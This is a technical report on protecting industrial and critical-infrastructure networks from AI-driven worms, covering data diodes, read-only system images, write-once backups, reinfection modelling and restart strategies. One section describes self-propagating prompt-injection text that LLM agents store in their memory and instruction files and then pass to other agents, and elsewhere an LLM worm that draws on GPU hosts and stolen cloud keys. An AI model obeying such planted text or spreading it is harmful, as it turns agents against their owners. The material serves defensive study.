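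The model itself might come in over the link, though. The larger model in Air and colleagues' tests has 119 gigabytes of weights, which would take about 26 minutes to transfer at the fastest reliable speed that Story and den Besten measured. A limit on file size at the proxy would prevent this.

| Link | Spread of a worm | Remote control | Use of a distant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | Blocked into the plant, possible out of it | Operator receives data but cannot send commands | Questions leave, answers cannot return |
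| Inward | Possible into the plant, blocked out of it | Operator can send commands but sees no results | Questions cannot leave |
| One in each direction | Possible both ways, within the limits of the filters | Possible both ways | Possible both ways |

Organisations that need two-way exchange sometimes install one diode in each direction. In 2016 NCC Group, which sells diodes, recommended this as safer than an ordinary connection, provided that strong filters limit what passes. For example, the filters might allow only PDF files in and only email out. In the joint guidance ten years later, the agencies call a pair of diodes an "anti-pattern", a design to avoid, when software on the trusted side processes untrusted content and coordinates the two flows. Their caution makes more sense against an AI worm, because a language model's questions and answers are text, and a link that lets emails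 out and documents in could carry both.

### Slammer at Davis-Besse

A data diode protects only the cable it is on. *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the Slammer worm reached the plant network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, on 25 January 2003 through a connection that the plant's computer engineers had overlooked.

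The owner's corporate firewall blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a private line into the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's firm, crossed the private line and spread through the corporate network into the plant's, where its traffic left the computers unable to communicate. The display that summarises the plant's safety readings was down for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The control and protection systems were unaffected. NRC rules already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication", according to a statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003).

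Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. The NRC had also ordered operators in February 2002 to look out for connections that bypass their defences, but the company's IT department dealt with the order without telling the plant engineers.

An outward diode from the plant to the corporate network would have kept the worm out of the plant, although the worm would still have spread through the offices. Replacing the corporate firewall with a diode would not have helped, because the private line would have bypassed that too. Davis-Besse's owner later installed a firewall between the corporate network and the plant, patched the server and began documenting every external connection. Such a list is hard to complete. The joint guidance gives the example of an unsecured radio link missing from the network diagrams. An AI agent that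 examines each machine it captures may find such a link before the owner does.

### Removable media, laptops and vendor access

A plant behind an outward diode still needs updates. Staff often carry them in on USB sticks or discs, which can also carry malware. NCC Group cites the best-known case, Stuxnet. This worm, discovered in 2010, spread on USB sticks and sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by reprogramming the Siemens controllers that ran them.

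Stuxnet carried prewritten attacks for equipment its developers had studied. An AI worm on a USB stick could adapt to whatever it found, but only if it carried a model and reached a computer able to run it. Otherwise, it would be limited to prewritten attacks. A small model of about 4.5 gigabytes fits on almost any stick. An inward diode with strict filters may be safer than sticks that staff also use elsewhere, because every file then passes through one checkpoint.

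A maintenance laptop can bypass a diode just as a USB stick can, but it is also a complete computer. The joint guidance describes malware that spreads after someone connects an infected laptop to a production network. A powerful laptop might also run a small model, in which case the worm would need no outside contact while the technician was on site. It could collect new instructions when the laptop was back on the internet.

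Vendor access is harder to secure because a technician who repairs equipment remotely has to send commands and see the results. A single diode carries data in only one direction, so a plant that allows remote repair also needs a two-way connection. The guidance warns that on a network without internal barriers, a contractor with a remote connection to one machine may be able to reach all the others. The agencies recommend routing vendors through a monitored server in the buffer network and switching access on only when needed. This gives an intruder less time, but a worm on the vendor's computer could still act during an authorised session. The stricter alternative is to have the vendor work on site, though a laptop the technician brings could also carry malware.

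### Flaws in gateway software

The proxies in a unidirectional gateway are ordinary computers running complicated software. On 29 May 2026 the industrial security company Nozomi Networks disclosed several flaws in the WF-500, a gateway made by Waterfall Security Solutions. Its *Out-of-bounds Read* (2026) describes a memory error that let an attacker with access to the sending computer run code on the receiving one. The error affected versions up to 7.10.0.0 and is fixed in 7.10.1.0. Its *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an OS Command* (2026) describes a flaw with the same effect on gateways that have a MySQL database connector, which is fixed in version 7.10.0.0.

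Both attacks travel in the permitted direction, so the one-way hardware does not block them. On an outward gateway, they could let a worm already in the plant reach the office side. On an inward gateway, they would be much more serious, because the receiving computer is inside the protected network.

In another advisory with the same title and date, Nozomi Networks describes a flaw in the gateway's web management console. An attacker who could reach the console over a network could run commands on the sending or receiving computer without logging in. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 7.10.0.0 fixes it. None of the three advisories reports data crossing the link in the wrong direction. The hardware limited the damage, but owners still have to patch the proxies as they would any other server.

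Formal evaluations can give buyers some assurance. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, a laboratory tests a product against a security target, a document listing the protections its maker claims. NCC Group cites a certificate for its own diode at EAL7, the highest level, which covers design, implementation and supply chain. Waterfall also has a security target for its gateway, *Waterfall Unidirectional Security Gateway WF-500 V2 Security Target* (2023). Buyers should check whether an evaluation includes the proxies or only the one-way hardware, and which software version the laboratory tested. Story and den Besten tested reliability, not resistance to attack, so their tests are no substitute for such an evaluation.

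### Physical side channels

Malware can also send data without a network cable, by making a computer give off signals that another device picks up. *COVID-bit* (2022) classifies these side channels as electromagnetic, magnetic, electric, optical, thermal or acoustic. The table gives data rates collected in *xLED* (2017) and *LED-it-GO* (2017), and distances from *LED-it-GO*.

| Class | Source of the signal | Highest published rate | Distance |
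|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | USB connection | 4,800 bits per second | About 5 to 10 metres |
| Optical | Hard-drive activity light | 4,000 bits per second | Needs a view of the light |
| Acoustic | Speakers | Under 100 bits per second | About 15 metres |
| Acoustic | Hard-drive noise | 10,000 bits per hour | About 15 metres |
| Thermal | Heat from the processor | 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres |

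The researchers who developed these methods measured most of the rates themselves, and faster channels may have appeared since 2017. Still, these rates are too slow for some uses. At 4,800 bits a second, copying the 119 gigabytes of weights would take more than six years, and copying a 4.5-gigabyte model would take almost three months.

Exchanging text with a distant model is more plausible. The fastest channel in the table could carry a question and answer totalling 10,000 characters in about 17 seconds, while the thermal channel would need more than a year. But the reply also has to get in, and most of these methods only carry data out. The thermal method works in both directions between neighbouring computers. *COVID-bit* also mentions ultrasonic communication between the speakers of two computers, and a laser-and-scanner method that crosses an air gap.

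All these methods require malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. A worm could not use them to infect a clean machine, because a clean machine does not process heat or sound as instructions. The methods are better suited to stealing small secrets. At the hard-drive light's top speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a tenth of a second. Plants that hold such keys can cover indicator lights, remove speakers and keep other computers at a distance.

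## Read-only system disks and unalterable backups

A data diode limits what can reach a machine, but it does not stop an intruder already on the machine from writing to the disk. If the machine starts its operating system from storage it cannot change, the intruder's changes to that system disappear at the next restart. Backups also need protection, because an intruder who destroys them can leave the owner with nothing to restore.

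### Running from a fixed image

An operating system normally writes to its disk all the time to save settings, add to logs and create temporary files. To run one from read-only storage, engineers add a temporary layer in working memory. When a program changes a settings file, the system copies the file from the read-only image into the layer and changes only the copy. Programs that open the file afterwards get the copy. Restarting the machine discards the layer and returns the machine to a fixed, known software image. This is called a clean restart.

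The image can be stored on a factory-pressed optical disc, which no drive can rewrite. A recordable disc is also safe in a drive that can only read, because the drive's laser is too weak to alter it. The image can also be stored on an ordinary drive behind a hardware write blocker, which passes read commands and discards write commands. Forensic examiners use write blockers to copy a suspect's drive without changing the evidence.

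Some machines have no system disk. Each time one starts, its firmware fetches a boot program from a server, and that program loads the operating system over the network. Administrators can update hundreds of these machines by replacing one image.

None of this protects other storage in the machine. A PC that starts from a disc may still have a hard disk inside, and an intruder with full control of the running system may be able to write to it. Removing the hard disk prevents this. It also leaves an AI worm less storage, so the worm would have to keep any model in working memory and download it again after each restart.

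### The US defence department's bootable desktop

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed Lightweight Portable Security, later renamed Trusted End Node Security (TENS), a Linux desktop that started from a CD or USB stick and ran entirely in memory. Route Fifty's *Air Force lab finds a simple way to support telework* (2010) quotes Richard Kutter, an engineer there, who wanted to let staff work from home "without buying them a computer". An employee restarted a home PC from the disc, so malware in the PC's usual operating system did not run.

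The NSA's *TENS Virtual Machine Guide* (2020) recommended starting TENS from removable media, but TENS did not yet support another protection, Secure Boot. Some users could switch Secure Boot off, which increased their risk from boot malware. For other users, the guide explained how to run TENS in a virtual machine inside their usual operating system. It warned that malware on the computer could then capture the screen and record keystrokes.

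A version compatible with Secure Boot appeared in 2021. The programme office closed that August, after the Defense Information Systems Agency stopped funding it and no other agency took it on.

No single product replaced TENS, but remote desktops now do a similar job. The U.S. Army's *BYOD brings personal devices to the Army network* (2024) describes two services that let staff use their own devices while the data stays in the cloud. Almost 25,000 people had this access by August 2023. The Defense Logistics Agency's guide *Virtual Desktop* (2025) describes a system that moves both processing and storage into the data centre. The change began before TENS ended. Amidon's *Desktop Anywhere* (2019) describes a remote desktop that the Air Force Reserve introduced.

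Remote desktops are easier to update than discs, and a lost laptop exposes no stored files. However, the employee's own operating system keeps running, so malware on it may be able to watch the session. The NSA gave the same warning about running TENS in a virtual machine. Starting TENS directly from a disc avoided that risk.

### What enforces the write protection

Many SD memory cards have a plastic tab marked "lock". The card reader senses the tab's position and reports it to the computer, but the computer's software can ignore it, and the card cannot enforce the lock itself because the tab is not connected to its circuits. A write-protect switch on a USB stick can give stronger protection if it controls the stick's own electronics, but that protection depends on the stick's firmware.

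A software write filter is weaker than a hardware write lock or a disc. Windows offers one for public kiosks and industrial PCs. It redirects changes to a temporary layer, which protects well against accidental changes and malware with few privileges. But an administrator can turn the filter off, and so can an AI worm that has gained administrative access.

Android phones use cryptography to protect the partition, or section of storage, that holds the operating system. The manufacturer divides the partition into 4,096-byte blocks and calculates a 32-byte hash of each. A block holds 128 hashes, so the hashes of a 4-gigabyte partition's 1,048,576 data blocks fill 8,192 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill another 64, and the hashes of those 64 fit in a single block. The manufacturer signs the hash of this last block, called the root hash.

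The phone checks the signature when it starts. Whenever it reads a data block for the first time, it checks the hashes that link the block to the root. If a check fails, the phone rejects the block. The hashes take up less than 1 per cent of the partition's size.

An intruder who fully controls the phone may still be able to overwrite blocks and stop it from starting, but cannot make it accept an altered system without the signing key or a flaw in the checking code. To update the phone, the manufacturer sends a new image and a newly signed root hash.

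| Storage | What protects the contents | What an intruder with full control of the operating system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed disc, or any disc in a read-only drive | The medium or the drive | Cannot change the contents |
| Drive behind a hardware write blocker | A separate device that discards write commands | Cannot change the contents unless the blocker has a flaw |
| USB stick whose switch controls its electronics | The stick's firmware | Needs a flaw in that firmware |
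| SD card with the tab set to "lock" | Software on the computer | Can ignore the tab |
| Disk with a software write filter | The operating system | Can turn off the filter |
| Android system partition | Hash checks against a signed root | Can damage the system but not run an altered one |

### Image servers

Starting hundreds of machines from one server also gives an intruder a single point to attack. If a worm alters the server's image, every machine that restarts will load the altered version, and the worm doesn't have to break into any of them. Restarting a machine then reloads the malware instead of removing it.

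Remote desktops have the same weakness. The State of Oklahoma, for example, bases its virtual desktops on a "golden image", a single base configuration of the operating system, applications and security tools. Under its security standard, the state's Cyber Command is the system administrator. This limits who can make changes but makes those administrators' accounts valuable to an attacker.

A stronger design keeps the signing key on a separate machine and has every client check the whole image before using it. Secure Boot alone may not be enough, because it checks the boot loader and kernel but not necessarily the other programs in the image. An Android-style hash tree can cover those. Administrators can also store the image on the server behind a hardware write lock and remove the lock only for updates.

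Signatures do not help if the image was already unsafe when the administrators signed it. They may have built it on an infected computer, or included a default password that now works on every machine. Building each image from verified sources is therefore safer than copying a machine that has been in use.

### Updates, logs and working data

A read-only image also preserves its flaws until someone replaces it. If forty machines start from discs, someone has to deliver forty new discs for each update. That would make it hard to follow the Swiss agency's advice to install critical updates on exposed systems within 24 hours. A central image on a server can be updated in that time, which is a good reason to accept the server's extra risk if it is well protected.

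If a machine keeps its logs in the temporary layer, a restart erases the evidence of how an intruder got in. The layer can also fill up, which takes 80 hours if it has 4 gigabytes available and programs write 50 megabytes an hour. Machines with read-only disks should therefore send their logs to another computer as they create them, preferably one that stores them in a form nobody can alter.

Some working data must survive a restart, such as the measurements in a plant's historian database. Engineers therefore usually put the operating system on a read-only disk and store this data on a separate writable one, where an intruder can still change the data.

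### Write-once backups

Unalterable backups can protect data that must stay writable while people use it. The main options differ in what prevents an intruder from overwriting the copies.

Recording on a write-once optical disc permanently changes a layer inside it. Magnetic tape is physically rewritable, but write-once cartridges contain a chip that identifies them, and the tape drive's firmware blocks any attempt to overwrite their data. Malware on the backup server would need a flaw in that firmware to overwrite the data. No software can alter even an ordinary tape while it is on a shelf. A tape in an automated library lacks this protection because the backup server can load it.

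Retention-locked storage uses disks or a cloud service whose software blocks anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. A privileged administrator can remove some locks early, so an intruder who steals that administrator's password can too. Stricter locks apply to administrators as well, but they are still enforced by the storage system's software rather than by hardware. They also depend on the system's clock, so an intruder who can move it forward could make them expire early.

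Object First (2026), a company that sells unalterable backup storage, commissioned a survey of 700 managers at organisations with 1,000 to 9,999 employees. Only 16 per cent said that their backup storage had the strictest protection, which prevents changes even by the most privileged administrator or by an attacker with every password.

Many organisations encrypt their backups. An intruder who destroys the only copy of the key makes those backups unreadable, even if the data cannot be altered. The key therefore needs an offline copy as well.

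### How often attackers reach backups

Attackers who encrypt data for ransom have a strong reason to attack the backups first, because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) reports a survey of 2,974 organisations in 14 countries, all hit by ransomware in the previous year. Attackers tried to compromise the backups in 94 per cent of cases and succeeded in 57 per cent of those attempts, so they compromised the backups of about 54 per cent of victims. Attempts succeeded most often in energy, oil, gas and utilities (79 per cent), a sector that accounted for 183 of the victims surveyed.

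| Outcome | Backups compromised | Backups not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers encrypted data | 85% | 52% |
| Victim paid to recover encrypted data | 67% | 36% |
| Median recovery cost | $3 million | $375,000 |
| Full recovery within a week | 26% | 46% |

(A chart in the same document puts the first figure at 89 per cent, but 85 fits Sophos' statement that encryption was 63 per cent more likely.)

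Sophos sells security services, including monitoring of backup systems, so it benefits from alarming results. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the backups. Sophos acknowledges that organisations with poorly protected backups may have had weaker defences generally, which would have made recovery more expensive anyway. A 2025 survey sponsored by Object First found that attempts were similarly common. According to Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust*, 96 per cent of organisations attacked in the previous two years said attackers had targeted their backups at least once.

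Newer surveys give mixed evidence on whether recovery is improving. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* found that 66 per cent of 1,214 victims with encrypted data had used backups to recover, up from 54 per cent a year earlier, and that 48 per cent had paid the ransom. Some had done both. In Object First's 2026 survey, only 39 per cent of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57 per cent in 2024. Both trends could be real if more victims are using backups but recovering less data from them.

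Veeam's *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* gives somewhat better results. In its survey, 44 per cent of victims recovered less than three-quarters of the affected data, and 28 per cent recovered all of it. Compare the Cloud, a technology news site, puts the sample at over 900 and notes that Veeam sells the kind of product its survey favours.

*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, analysed 382 attacks from the records of the Dutch police and an incident response company, so its evidence does not depend on a backup vendor. Victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay the ransom, according to GÉANT's *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims*. If this is a ratio of odds, as is usual for such models, a payment rate of 50 per cent among victims without recoverable backups would imply a rate of about 3.5 per cent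 among those with them. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), also found that fully recoverable backups sharply reduced payment, but it used largely the same cases.

Some ransomware victims have no backups to protect. NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, reports that this was true of 58 per cent of victims in one official count.

### Restoring from an unalterable copy

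*Ransomware Economics* (Meurs et al.) gives three reasons why backups may not be enough. Attackers look for backups and delete them, restoring can be slower or more expensive than the victim expected, and attackers can threaten to publish stolen data even if the victim restores everything. Write-once storage solves only the first problem. At 400 megabytes a second, roughly the speed of a modern tape drive, reading back 100 terabytes takes almost three days. Owners who have never practised a full restoration may not know how long it takes until they have to do one during an attack.

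An unalterable backup also preserves whatever the intruder had already changed. Cohesity's *Threat Intelligence Report* warns that intruders may stay in a network through several backup cycles, so the owner has to check older copies as well as the latest. Suppose a company backs up its data every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. If it discovers an intruder after ten days, about 20 backups from before the break-in remain. If it takes 40 days, none remain, even though the storage worked as promised. Keeping one copy a month for a year would help, although restoring an old copy loses recent work.

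Owners can reduce that loss by reinstalling the operating system and applications from a verified image, then restoring only the data from the latest backup and checking it before use. For a PLC, the data includes setpoints. The control logic should come from a version that an engineer approved before the intrusion, because a copy taken from the controller afterwards may contain the attacker's changes.

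## Reinfection and survival outside protected storage

A worm can survive clean restarts by reinfecting cleaned machines through weaknesses that are still open. It does not have to persist on any one machine, as long as its copies take over machines, on average, at least as fast as restarts clean them.

Two worms, Code Red in 2001 and Mirai in 2016, lived in working memory and spread widely even though a restart removed them.

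### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 26 June 2001. The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order. A version that chose addresses at random replaced it on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours in *Code-Red*, with new infections peaking at 2,000 a minute.

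Restarting a computer removed the worm but did not fix the flaw it had exploited. On 19 July, so many copies were scanning for vulnerable machines that some computers were infected while their owners were still installing the patch. Moore and colleagues also considered reinfection likely with the slower first version, because each new copy went through the same list and would soon reach a restarted machine again. They did not measure how long reinfection took.

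However, their data contain a rough natural experiment, because people switched off their office computers at the end of the day. The number of infected machines fell in the afternoon and evening and rose sharply at about 8 am local time. Switching a machine off cleared the worm from its memory, so a machine that was spreading the worm again the next morning had probably been reinfected. Nightly shutdowns in one time zone could not end the outbreak while copies were running in others. The evidence is clearest for the first days of August, because on 4 August an unrelated worm called CodeRedII began attacking the same servers, and the researchers could not tell the two apart in their measurements.

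CodeRedII survived restarts and left a back door for attackers. *Code-Red Worms*, by CAIDA, the research centre that tracked the outbreak, recommends that owners install the patch before removing the worm, because a machine cleaned first could be reinfected before it was patched.

Many owners were slow to patch their machines. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. When it restarted on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share of the original victims rose substantially only after this outbreak, from 32 to 64 per cent.

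### Mirai

Mirai infected home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying 62 common default usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) put its peak at 600,000 infections. *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, from the US government agency CISA, advised owners to disconnect an infected device, restart it while it was offline, change the password and only then reconnect it. CISA gave a similar warning about Sierra Wireless network gateways, saying that a restart removes Mirai but a gateway that keeps its default password will probably be reinfected.

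Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, measured how soon devices are reinfected after a restart. They infected seven vulnerable devices with Mirai, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet, three times each. The restart stopped the worm on all seven. One device still had the worm's file in storage, but nothing ran it.

| Device | Average time to reinfection |
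|---|---|
| Router | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Satellite TV receiver | 5 minutes 35 seconds |
| First network storage unit | 14 minutes 35 seconds |
| Printer | 19 minutes |
| Third network storage unit | 37 minutes 47 seconds |
| Second network storage unit | 47 minutes 9 seconds |
| Camera | None within 48 hours |

At that speed, a router that restarted once a day would be clean for less than two minutes a day. One device avoided infection because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password, and Mirai's constant guessing kept it locked. Limiting login attempts therefore protected it better than restarting.

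In people's homes, by contrast, reinfection was rare. Çetin and colleagues followed 97 customers whose European internet provider had cut off their connections and told them about the infection. Only five were reinfected in the next five months. Some customers had unplugged the device or reset their router, which can close the openings that Mirai used. But in a control group of 43 customers who received no warning, 74 per cent were also clean after two weeks and showed no sign of Mirai in the following three weeks. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for this. The laboratory times are best read as the worst case, for a device with a default password and a direct connection to the internet.

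Infections lasted longer on the provider's business network, with a median of 198 hours against 66 in the control group. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart their devices less often. If so, memory-only malware should last even longer in industrial plants, where computers may run for months without a restart.

### A model of restarts and reinfection

A standard model of epidemics shows how often machines would have to restart to stop a worm:

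**dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − rI**

I is the number of infected machines and N is the total number of machines. The left side is the change in I per day. The spread rate b is the number of machines that one copy would infect per day if all the others were clean. As the worm spreads, more of its targets are already infected, so the model multiplies b by the clean share, 1 − I/N. The last term is the number of machines that clean restarts disinfect each day, where r is the average number of restarts per machine per day.

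The outbreak levels off when new infections equal restarts, which gives:

**I/N = 1 − r/b**

If r is as large as b or larger, the infected share falls to zero.

The Toronto and Cambridge worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. With one machine infected at the start and no restarts, the model reproduces this if b = ln(32)/5, or about 0.69 a day. At that rate, the number of infected machines at first doubles roughly once a day.

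If each machine restarts once a week on average, r is 1/7, or about 0.14. The infected share then settles at 1 − 0.14/0.69, or about 79 per cent, which is 26 machines. With daily restarts, r is 1 and the outbreak dies out. The threshold is about one restart every 35 hours.

This is only an illustration. In the model, every machine is equally vulnerable, but in the experiment about ten stayed uninfected all week, and no host restarted on a schedule. The growth curve also differs from the model's. Guan and colleagues report that growth was roughly linear at first, which works out at 3.3 machines a day. If the worm kept spreading at that rate however few copies it had, for instance because the attacker's own machine went on launching attacks, daily restarts would leave about three machines infected instead of none.

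The model also assumes that a machine is as hard to infect the second time as the first. That is doubtful for this worm, because its copies saved the passwords they found to a shared store. A copy returning to a cleaned machine might already have a working password and could skip most of the search.

Conventional worms can spread far too fast for restarts to help. Moore and colleagues found that a version of this model with no restart term and a spread rate of 1.6 an hour fitted Code Red's growth reasonably well. That rate is about 55 times the one in the example, and stopping the outbreak would have required every machine to restart about every 38 minutes. Daily restarts look useful against an AI worm because it spreads slowly, and they will become less useful as models get faster.

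### Staggered and simultaneous restarts

The 79 per cent figure assumes that restarts happen at random times. A fixed rota works a little better. If each machine restarts exactly every seven days, with restarts spread evenly over the week, about 72 per cent of machines remain infected. The threshold also moves from a restart every 1.4 days to one every 2.9 days. On a rota, a newly infected machine waits on average only half the interval for its next restart, rather than the full average interval it would wait if restarts were random.

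On any staggered restart schedule, though, some copies of the worm are always running while others are erased. If every machine is off at the same moment, no copy of a worm that lives only in memory survives to reinfect them. Staff must therefore shut down all the machines before starting any of them, because a restarted machine could catch the worm from one that is still running.

A single missed copy, perhaps on a laptop someone took home or an unlisted server, can undo a simultaneous restart. In the model, one surviving copy brings the infection back to 26 machines within a week. Weekly simultaneous restarts would still keep the average at about 11 infected machines, or a third of the network, compared with 26 for random weekly restarts.

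Few plants can switch everything off at once, but staff could disconnect one section of the network, restart all its machines together, repair the known weaknesses and then reconnect it. This applies the advice for Mirai to a group of machines. It is harder to complete against an AI worm because the worm may return through a different weakness, whereas changing one default password was enough to keep Mirai out.

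### Fewer network links

Guan and colleagues call their fully connected test network the worst case. They recommend dividing networks into small segments but did not test this. In the model, removing links lowers b. If a copy picks its targets at random and firewalls block half of the paths, half of its attacks never reach their targets and b falls from 0.69 to 0.35.

| Links left | b per day | Infected with weekly restarts | Every three days | Every two days | Daily |
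|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 79% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| Half | 0.35 | 59% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter | 0.17 | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A fifth | 0.14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restarts and blocked links therefore reinforce each other. With a fifth of the links left, weekly restarts are just enough to end the outbreak. (Four per cent of 33 is about one machine, and chance would probably finish off an outbreak that small.)

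The table assumes that b falls in proportion to the number of links, which may be too optimistic. Each attack took the laboratory worm so long that a copy that can reach eight machines may spend as much time attacking as one that can reach 32, and b would then hardly change until the copy ran out of targets. Splitting the network completely limits the worm whether or not b falls. If an owner divides 33 machines into three groups of 11 with no links between them, a worm that starts in one group can infect at most 11 machines. A data diode blocks traffic between groups in one direction only.

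### What hardware locks leave exposed

A worm can also survive in places that a locked disk or chip does not cover, even if every machine restarts at once.

| Place | Why write protection does not help | What removes the worm or its access |
|---|---|---|
| Running memory | Programs must be able to write to it | A restart |
| Valid passwords and login keys | They work from any machine that can reach the login service | Replacing them |
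| Cloud accounts | The machines belong to another company and keep running | Closing sessions, replacing keys and deleting unknown machines |
| Software repositories | Developers need to change the code | Rebuilding from a version that someone has checked |
| AI agents' instruction and memory files | The agent needs to write to some of them | Restoring or deleting the files |

In the laboratory network, the worm used passwords it found on one host to log in to others, and added its own login keys to machines. On a machine with a read-only system disk, an added key disappears at the next restart. But the restart doesn't invalidate a stolen password, since the service that checks it may run on another machine. Owners should replace passwords from a machine they know to be clean, and replace them again if they later find a surviving copy of the worm that could have collected the new ones.

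**Cloud accounts.** An office computer often holds keys that let programs rent servers or send questions to a commercial language model. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using these keys, to show that it could manage without them. They warn that a future worm could use such keys to expand and to depend less on the victim's own hardware. Nothing that happens at the plant would affect a copy on a rented server. But the cloud company can shut the server down and the model's provider can cancel the key, while nobody can cut off a model running on a captured machine in these ways.

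**Software repositories** hold the shared code from which a company builds its programs and system images. If a worm used a developer's login to alter that code, the company's own build system could put the worm into the next signed image. Guan and colleagues did not test attacks on the software supply chain, so this is an inference from how such systems work. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes this attack harder, unless the worm has both people's passwords.

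### Instruction and memory files of AI agents

Long-running AI agents keep their instructions, task lists and memories in ordinary files, which the software around the model loads at start-up or on a schedule. Zha and Wang examined three open-source systems of this kind in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026). The malware they studied was text rather than a program. An agent that read it saved it in one of its own files, later loaded it again and passed it on to other agents.

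The text survived restarts on all three systems and spread through chains of three agents, including one that crossed from one system to another, with no human action needed after the first message. It relied on permissions the agents already had, not on a software flaw. An agent with few permissions could pass the text to one that was allowed to run commands, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. In a separate comparison, the language models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied every time. These models are old by late 2026, and the paper does not give the number of trials, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

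Zha and Wang found 31 files or similar stores that could carry the worm's text. The contents of 26 entered the model's input as part of the user's request, and those of the other five as part of its standing instructions. The models obeyed text in the user's request more often. Restricting permissions was only a partial defence, because an agent that could not send messages still kept the text, and one that could not write files still passed it on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

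Their proposed defence has four parts:

- The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and rules. Only an administrator can, through a separate signed update.
- New memories go into a waiting area that the agent does not load automatically. A fixed program admits only short structured entries from permitted sources, with an expiry date, and rejects free-form instructions.
- If untrusted text has reached an ordinary file, the software refuses to load that file into a model that can still take risky actions.
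- After an agent reads untrusted material such as a web page, it can summarise it but cannot send messages, run commands or change lasting files without approval.

In tests on one of the three systems, this defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated. They also prove that the worm cannot complete its cycle if every relevant read and action passes through the controlling software and the labels marking untrusted files are never lost. The proof does not cover an intruder who controls the operating system and can bypass that software. They have not yet published how much the checks slow an agent down.

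Hardware write protection would suit an agent's fixed instructions well. An owner could put them on a read-only disk, where even an intruder with full control of the machine could not change them. The agent's memories have to change, so they need software checks instead. If the memory files are on a separate writable disk, a clean restart reloads any malicious text in them.

### Isolating machines with graphics processors

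Five of the 33 hosts in the laboratory network represented machines with GPUs, and copies of the worm on the other 28 were designed to rely on those five for access to a model. If one GPU machine became overloaded or went offline, requests from the copies went to another.

Cutting off every GPU machine would probably disable the dependent copies, though this is an inference from the worm's design that Guan and colleagues did not test. A copy without a model would still run, as would any back door already in place, and the copy could resume its attacks if it reached a model again. Until then, b would be close to zero, and a weekly restart rota would remove the last memory-only copy within seven days.

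Defenders would have to isolate nearly every GPU machine. In the main runs, the shared pool could answer about ten questions at once for each network, and a single GPU of either type used in the pool could handle three to six. Missing one GPU machine might therefore leave the worm with 30 to 60 per cent of its laboratory capacity, enough to keep spreading, though more slowly.

The model may also be outside the network. In the experiment, the worm started by using GPU machines elsewhere that it was assumed to have already captured. Defenders would also need to block outgoing connections and cancel any keys for commercial models. They should block connections at a network switch or firewall, since the worm may control the software on the GPU machine itself.

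In a plant with one or two GPU machines, isolating them could be quicker than cleaning every computer. This becomes less effective as smaller models improve. If Zhou and Freeman are right that worms will soon run on cheap consumer hardware, fewer copies will depend on a GPU machine.

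## How much critical infrastructure could adopt these measures

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss would seriously disrupt a country, such as electricity, water and healthcare. No one appears to have published an estimate of how much of it could adopt hardware write protection or one-way links. Surveys provide some of the numbers needed for an estimate, but the rest have to be assumed.

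Market forecasts for data diodes measure revenue rather than the number of sites, so they can't show how much critical infrastructure could adopt the devices. A device sold this year may replace an older one or go to an army.

### Current use of one-way gateways

The most useful figures come from (CS)2AI-KPMG's *2022 Control System Cyber Security Report*, an annual survey by an association of industrial security professionals, sponsored mainly by the consulting firm KPMG. In the results reproduced by Development Asia (2023), 46.5 per cent of organisations with mature security programmes used one-way gateways or data diodes, compared with 29.2 per cent of those with immature programmes.

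These are shares of organisations, so a water company with one gateway at its largest treatment works and none at its 200 pumping stations counts as a user. The survey also reached people interested in industrial security, so it probably missed many small operators with no security staff. For both reasons, the share of sites with a gateway must be lower. Assuming a typical user has gateways at between a tenth and a half of its sites, roughly 3 to 23 per cent of sites have one.

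One-way gateways have not been a priority for most practitioners. The *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (2023), from the security training company SANS Institute, drew more than 700 responses. Respondents put one-way gateways second from last when asked what mattered most to their security programmes that year.

### Remote access and old equipment

A one-way link rules out ordinary remote access, so before installing one, an operator has to know who connects to the site remotely. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a commercially sponsored SANS survey of 330 professionals. Thirty-one per cent had no formal central list of their remote access points, or no list at all, so their organisations cannot yet tell what a one-way link would cut off.

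In the same survey, 22 per cent of respondents had had an incident in the previous year, and half of these, only about 36 organisations, reported unauthorised access from outside. No more than 13 per cent of all respondents had fully introduced the strictest controls on remote access, such as recording each session or approving it as it happens. When asked what prevented full control, 60 per cent named a lack of staff, time or money and 46 per cent named incompatible old systems.

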